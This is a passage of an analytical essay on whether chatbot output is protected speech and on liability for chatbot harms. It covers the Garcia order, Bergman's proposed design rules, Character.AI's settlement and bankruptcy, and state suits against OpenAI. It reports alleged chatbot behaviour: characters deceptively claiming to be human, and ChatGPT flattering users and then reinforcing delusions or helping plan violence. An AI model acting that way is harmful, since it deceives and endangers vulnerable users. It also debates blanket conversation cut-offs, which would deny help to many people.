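Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the suit would violate "the public's right to receive protected speech", according to a filing by its lawyer Jonathan Blavin quoted by Courthouse News. The company largely avoids the question of whether software can intend anything, because this right belongs to the reader. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case against a new tax gets ideas from the answer, whether or not anyone intended to express them.

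The free-speech group FIRE focuses on the people who use the software. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, it argues that AI output deserves protection like expression created with any other tool. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that recognising AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine what AI may say. His argument is probably the most serious objection to Bergman's second argument. If a chatbot's answers aren't speech, a state that wanted to stop chatbots from criticising its governor would face a much lower constitutional barrier, and the rule would cover ChatGPT's answers about politics as well as Character.AI's romances.

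Decades of rulings also support the companies. Blavin cited suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) adds a case over a killing that a mother blamed on the video game Mortal Kombat. In the two game cases, the courts refused to treat the games as products because the alleged harm came from the ideas in them. There is good reason for this rule, because if ideas were products, a novelist who had taken every care could still owe damages for what one disturbed reader did.

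The 2011 video game ruling, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, is the companies' best precedent. The Supreme Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. A role-playing chatbot has most of these features. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) calls the opinion a "formidable bulwark" against lawmakers and litigators who would weaken protection for new technologies.

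A chatbot's replies differ from a published work, though, and Rinkerman illustrates this by comparing Sewell Setzer's chats with a library book. Osbourne recorded one song for everybody and couldn't know who was listening, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. It can be made more careful with him without changing what anyone else reads, so the worry about the novelist has less force. *Brown* did protect an interactive medium, but the games in that case mostly ran on scripts people had written in advance.

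### What the *Garcia* order decided

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed both sides' arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

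On product liability, Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, but she followed a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff alleged that its design had distracted a driver. She treated Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices were the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting problems or excluding indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

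The mannerisms show how hard it is to separate design from expression. One of them is the typing indicator, but others are bits of text such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which look a lot like expression. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but a plaintiff could say that about nearly any content on nearly any app.

Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. She also agreed with the company that the intent requirement Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from a test for expressive conduct, such as flag burning, and not from cases about words. But she required speech to be expressive, and she faulted the defendants for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM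 are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that runs a chatbot.) They had compared chatbots to video games without showing how the two were alike. She was therefore "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed a claim under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16, mainly because neither side had argued the point properly. She also allowed a deceptive-practices claim over characters that insist they are real people. That claim may be the least vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, because the amendment doesn't protect misleading statements made to sell a product, but a court would first have to accept that a character's lines are part of the sales pitch.

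Bergman made much more of the order in the Senate, where he said Conway's observation "encapsulates why artificial intelligence is not entitled to First Amendment protection". He quoted sentences saying that speech is expressive, communicates ideas and has a message, but these only set out what the defendants had to show. Conway never held that AI output fails that test, and a company with a better brief could try to meet it. Bergman also left out the words "at this stage" and her ruling on users' rights.

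Critics thought even the court's cautious ruling went too far. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling "misses the mark", and FIRE called the analysis "cursory". FIRE backed the company's request for an immediate appeal, warning that the order might otherwise go unreviewed for years. The court refused in July 2025, and the case then settled, so no higher court reviewed the order.

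The order does not bind other judges, and it may be less persuasive in California, where SMVLC has sued OpenAI. Conway noted that a California trial court decided in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

### Lawful content and chatbot replies

Bergman told the senators that Congress should "take no action to remove or moderate lawful content" on social media, no matter how offensive, and asked whom they would trust to decide which speech is harmful. About a month later, he told Hepburn that a chatbot should shut off when a conversation turns to suicide, the way an app locks out someone who keeps entering the wrong password.

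Unlike a password lockout, this one depends on the subject of the conversation, and it is lawful to talk about suicide. Hepburn pointed out that chatbots have trouble telling a person in danger from one who is venting. Bergman replied, "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all." Applied strictly, that rule could also cut off a novelist writing about suicide, or a parent asking how to help a suicidal child.

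Bergman can reconcile the two positions if a chatbot's replies are not speech, because his plea to Congress was about what people post. A company is also free to end a conversation whenever it likes. But a jury that awards damages because a company didn't do so is applying state law, and Character Technologies argued that this regulates speech through tort law. If the courts agree that the output is speech, Bergman's claims about age checks, warnings and deception could probably survive. His objections to affection and constant agreement would be much less likely to survive, because they concern lawful things that the chatbot writes.

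A ruling from August 2026 helps Bergman on the narrower question of algorithms. A federal court in San Jose declined to block a California law that restricts "addictive feeds" for children without parental consent. Masnick (2026) attacks the decision in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, arguing that the law covers practically any personalised recommendation system. The case concerned feeds of other people's posts, so it supports Bergman's account of social media more than his account of chatbots.

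Joshi's suit directly raises the question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In October 2026 Joshi told the federal court in Florida that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which has been sceptical of attempts to relabel speech as conduct. It struck down limits on what Florida doctors could ask patients about guns, and later blocked local bans on a form of talk therapy for minors. Those cases involved human speakers, and OpenAI would still have to persuade the court that this makes no difference.

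## The liability and design changes Bergman asks for

Bergman wants companies to make changes while the courts argue about speech. In his interview with Hepburn, he asked for chatbots that don't imitate human relationships, a cut-off when a user talks about suicide, age limits that companies enforce with data they already hold, and a legal duty of care. He raised the age limits and the duty of care mainly about social media, but both carry over to chatbots. Character.AI has tried versions of the cut-off and the age limits.

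### Why Bergman expects liability to work

If a company never pays for the injuries its product causes, a safer design only costs it money, because the design takes engineering time and may make the product less absorbing. Liability makes the company pay for those injuries, so it should make any change that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. This doesn't require anyone at the company to become kinder or a regulator to know the right design in advance.

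Liability can lead to design changes only if a company expects to lose in court or reach an expensive settlement, and has the money to pay. The company also needs a fix that is cheaper than leaving the market or having its chatbot refuse to discuss certain subjects.

Bergman gets some support from JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. It concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies mostly failed to prevent harm, and it recommends laws that, like Bergman's approach, target design features instead of content. It also acknowledges that the remedies are untested and that there is little evidence linking particular features to harm across the population.

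### Ending the imitation of human relationships

Bergman told Hepburn that companies crossed a dangerous line when their chatbots began to form human-like emotional relationships, and that this was unnecessary. Users would lose very little if chatbots merely stopped claiming to be human, but Bergman's full demand would abolish companion chatbots, which some people would miss.

Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* makes the case for those users. It cites a study in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and over 90% of those who had found it helpful. Thirty users of Replika, a companion app, reportedly said it had saved their lives. The article argues that people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person, and so won't judge them or call the police. Alex Cardinell of Nomi.AI, another companion-app company,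 says his users are almost never replacing a human, because they had no one in that role.

These are mostly self-reports, and people would tend to say that a chatbot that flatters them had helped. But Bergman's experience is skewed the other way, since families come to him only when something has gone wrong. On this evidence, avoiding the risk is a reasonable rule for children, but it is hard to justify imposing it on adults.

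JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for companionship. That finding helps Bergman justify suing OpenAI, but it also means his rule would have to govern ChatGPT's tone with everyone, including people who just want a polite answer about a spreadsheet.

### Cutting off conversations about suicide

Bergman wants chatbots to lock out users who are in a suicidal or depressive spiral, much as a system locks out someone who enters wrong passwords. He says these users stay isolated for as long as the conversation goes on, even if the chatbot mixes in "smatterings of affirming content".

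A login system can check a password exactly, though, while a chatbot has to infer what a sentence means. Hepburn had tested several chatbots and told Bergman that Character.AI stops the conversation completely but relies on keywords, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep talking and offer crisis resources. She found that the chatbots struggle with remarks like "I'm not sure I want to be here", which could signal real danger or just a bad evening. A keyword filter can miss that remark and still cut off somebody who used a more alarming word out of frustration.

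Correct detection doesn't solve everything either. Techdirt warns that ending the conversation could make users feel they are beyond help, and that generic hotline messages can seem dismissive and sometimes make distress worse. Some people also avoid hotlines because they fear the police or involuntary treatment. Bergman's point about isolation is itself a reason not to end the conversation, because someone writing to a chatbot at 3 a.m. because nobody else is awake is left more alone when it turns off.

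Bergman replied, "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all", just before remarking that imitating human relationships may be inherently dangerous, so he probably meant that a company unable to tell despair from venting shouldn't offer this sort of conversation. That rule is coherent for an app that sells friendship but much harder to apply to a general assistant, because people will mention suicide to whatever they are typing into, and the company can only choose how the assistant responds. Based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, a strict cut-off would have shut out more than a million people a week.

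A cut-off could also connect the user to a person instead of showing a blank screen, which would answer much of the objection. Bergman didn't propose this. OpenAI's "trusted contact" feature partly does it, and Techdirt calls the idea interesting but doubts that it would protect the company from a lawsuit if the user still came to harm.

### Enforcing age limits with company data

Social media companies mostly check children's ages by asking them, which Bergman calls "ridiculous". He says the same companies choose advertisements based on how a child behaves online, not the age the child gave. He wants them to use this behavioral data to enforce a minimum age, and thinks it would work "in most instances".

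Bergman favours a minimum age of 16 for social media. He says that among the thousands of families his firm has represented, children who went online later were less likely to become addicted or seriously unwell. He also cites research on the adolescent brain. His firm's cases can't establish much on their own, because they leave out the children who started early and were fine.

JCOTS distinguishes between asking for a birthdate, inferring age from behaviour, and checking a document such as a driving licence. Bergman prefers inference, which spares most people from handing over identification. But it requires the company to analyse every user, adults included, and on a companion app that means analysing their most private conversations. This is in tension with his complaint that the "intimacy economy" lets companies learn too much about their users. He could reply that companies already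 do this analysis for profit and might as well do it for safety. That is a good answer for Meta, but a weaker one for a company that would have to start analysing its users.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is an example of the privacy problem because its users' chats could be sold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the attorneys general counted 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had said they were under 18. The company has since promised not to transfer any under-18 accounts to the buyer, but keeping that promise depends on its age checks. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 25 and the company never noticed, their chats could be transferred along with those of adults.

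### The duty of care and the two bills

Bergman says every American company except social media companies owes a duty of reasonable care. He already asks courts to recognise this duty in his negligence claims, and he wants Congress to write it into law through the Kids Online Safety Act. He also supports the GUARD Act, which deals with chatbots.

KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care, when they design features, to prevent foreseeable harms to minors such as suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Bergman described this requirement correctly. He gave the Senate vote as 93 in favour, but the bill passed by 91 to 3 in July 2024. It died in the House, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Bergman also said that it "bans certain product features", but the Senate bill mostly requires platforms to give minors ways to limit features such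 as autoplay and endless scrolling, with the most protective settings on by default.

KOSA would help Bergman's chatbot clients less than his enthusiasm for it suggests. It covers social platforms, games, messaging and video services, so it might well not apply to a standalone chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce its duty of care, and families would get no new right to sue.

Bergman told Hepburn that the GUARD Act would curtail chatbots "in a very limited circumstances", covering child sexual abuse material and conversations about suicide and mental health. The bill is broader than that. As introduced in October 2025, it would ban AI companions for minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also noted that week. Chatbot companies would have to verify every user's age by a more reliable method than a typed birthdate,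 and their chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human. Companies could also face fines of up to $100,000 over chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The age checks go well beyond Bergman's idea of using data that companies already hold, and would apply even to adults using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as getting help with a recipe.

In August 2026 JCOTS still described Congress's work on chatbots as proposals. State legislators have moved faster, introducing almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed one, despite a White House order discouraging onerous state AI laws. Ten of the new laws have provisions specifically for minors, perhaps partly because the order exempts child safety.

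The main worry about a duty of care is that companies will respond by withdrawing. Techdirt argues that liability for failing to prevent a suicide leaves a chatbot company with few good options, since a plaintiff could fault it for continuing the conversation, ending it or only giving out a hotline number. The usual reply is that the law requires reasonable care, not perfect results. That is a good reply, but it is hard to reconcile with Bergman's position that "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all", because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still get it wrong.

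### Character.AI as a test case

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Bergman told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". He said the ban was a step in the right direction and appeared to be a big one, but that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done.

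His allies were less enthusiastic about the ban. Garcia said the plan for checking ages was "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. Jain called the ban a good first step, but said it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. The ban is a problem for the theory that liability improves design, because Character.AI removed the users most likely to produce a sympathetic lawsuit and kept offering companionship to everyone else. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, approved of the ban as the kind of voluntary choice that the First Amendment encourages, and compared it to film and video-game ratings.

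On 7 January 2026 the parties in *Garcia* told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The defendants settled four other cases at the same time, and Bergman, who represented the plaintiffs in all five, declined to comment, according to KEYT. A few months later he praised the company again, telling Hepburn that it was taking accountability "in a way that no one else in the industry is", though "it took a lawsuit to get them there". He had a settlement to complete by then, so he risked little by praising the company, but the sequence of events fits his account.

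The settlement took most of the year to finish. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets, says that in July a California probate court approved a global settlement with "numerous claimants". Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on 15 October, so she can't bring it again. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Character.AI, Google and the founders each paid.

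Three days before that dismissal, on 12 October, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", without saying how much each had mattered. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, that the company took in about $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, computing cost a little over $6 million that month, more than the company's entire revenue.

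The lawsuits probably didn't bankrupt Character.AI by themselves. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reads the filings as showing that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may still have determined when the company went bankrupt, because a company that loses money every month depends on new investment, and according to the declaration, litigation and regulators deterred investors. There is less reason to blame the age ban, since monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, a period that includes the ban.

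Bergman declined to comment on Character.ai's bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent.

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. It won the licence at auction, and a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the app, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

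The sale exposes a gap in Bergman's theory, because damages can't do much to deter a company that is already running out of money. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI wants to sell "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the new owner will get the chatbots without most of the old liabilities, and any family that hasn't settled will have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds. The new owner can still be sued over what its chatbots do after the sale, so it has an incentive to prevent harm.

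### OpenAI and the state attorneys general

OpenAI has the money to fight, and it has changed ChatGPT without adopting Bergman's main demands. It withdrew GPT-4o, which Bergman considers among the worst models for safety. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls but still lets teenagers talk to the chatbot. Hepburn found that ChatGPT now links directly to the 988 crisis line when a user mentions suicide, but continues the conversation.

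It is hard to say how much liability drove these changes. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025, which looks like a response. But it had withdrawn an update that made its chatbot overly flattering that April, before the Raines or any of SMVLC's clients had sued the company.

SMVLC's suits against OpenAI had produced no finding of liability by 25 October, and no court had found any other chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. OpenAI therefore has less reason to expect large liability costs than Bergman would like.

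Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is a dangerous product. Bergman welcomed the suit, telling POLITICO that Florida can act "in the interests of the population in general", while his firm can act only for particular people (Mak, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*). He called the two kinds of suit complementary, based on his experience with social media.

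Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states have the same counsel and that their complaints share long passages. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Much of this resembles SMVLC's complaints. Other claims go well beyond companionship, such as those about "cyberhacking agents" reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

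The states rely on consumer-protection law, which may suit Bergman's argument better than his own lawsuits. A state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. It can also ask a judge to order changes to the product. The same approach won $942 million from Meta in August, although 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

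OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Bergman also wants industry-wide rules, but he would probably add that the industry had little interest in them before families started to sue.
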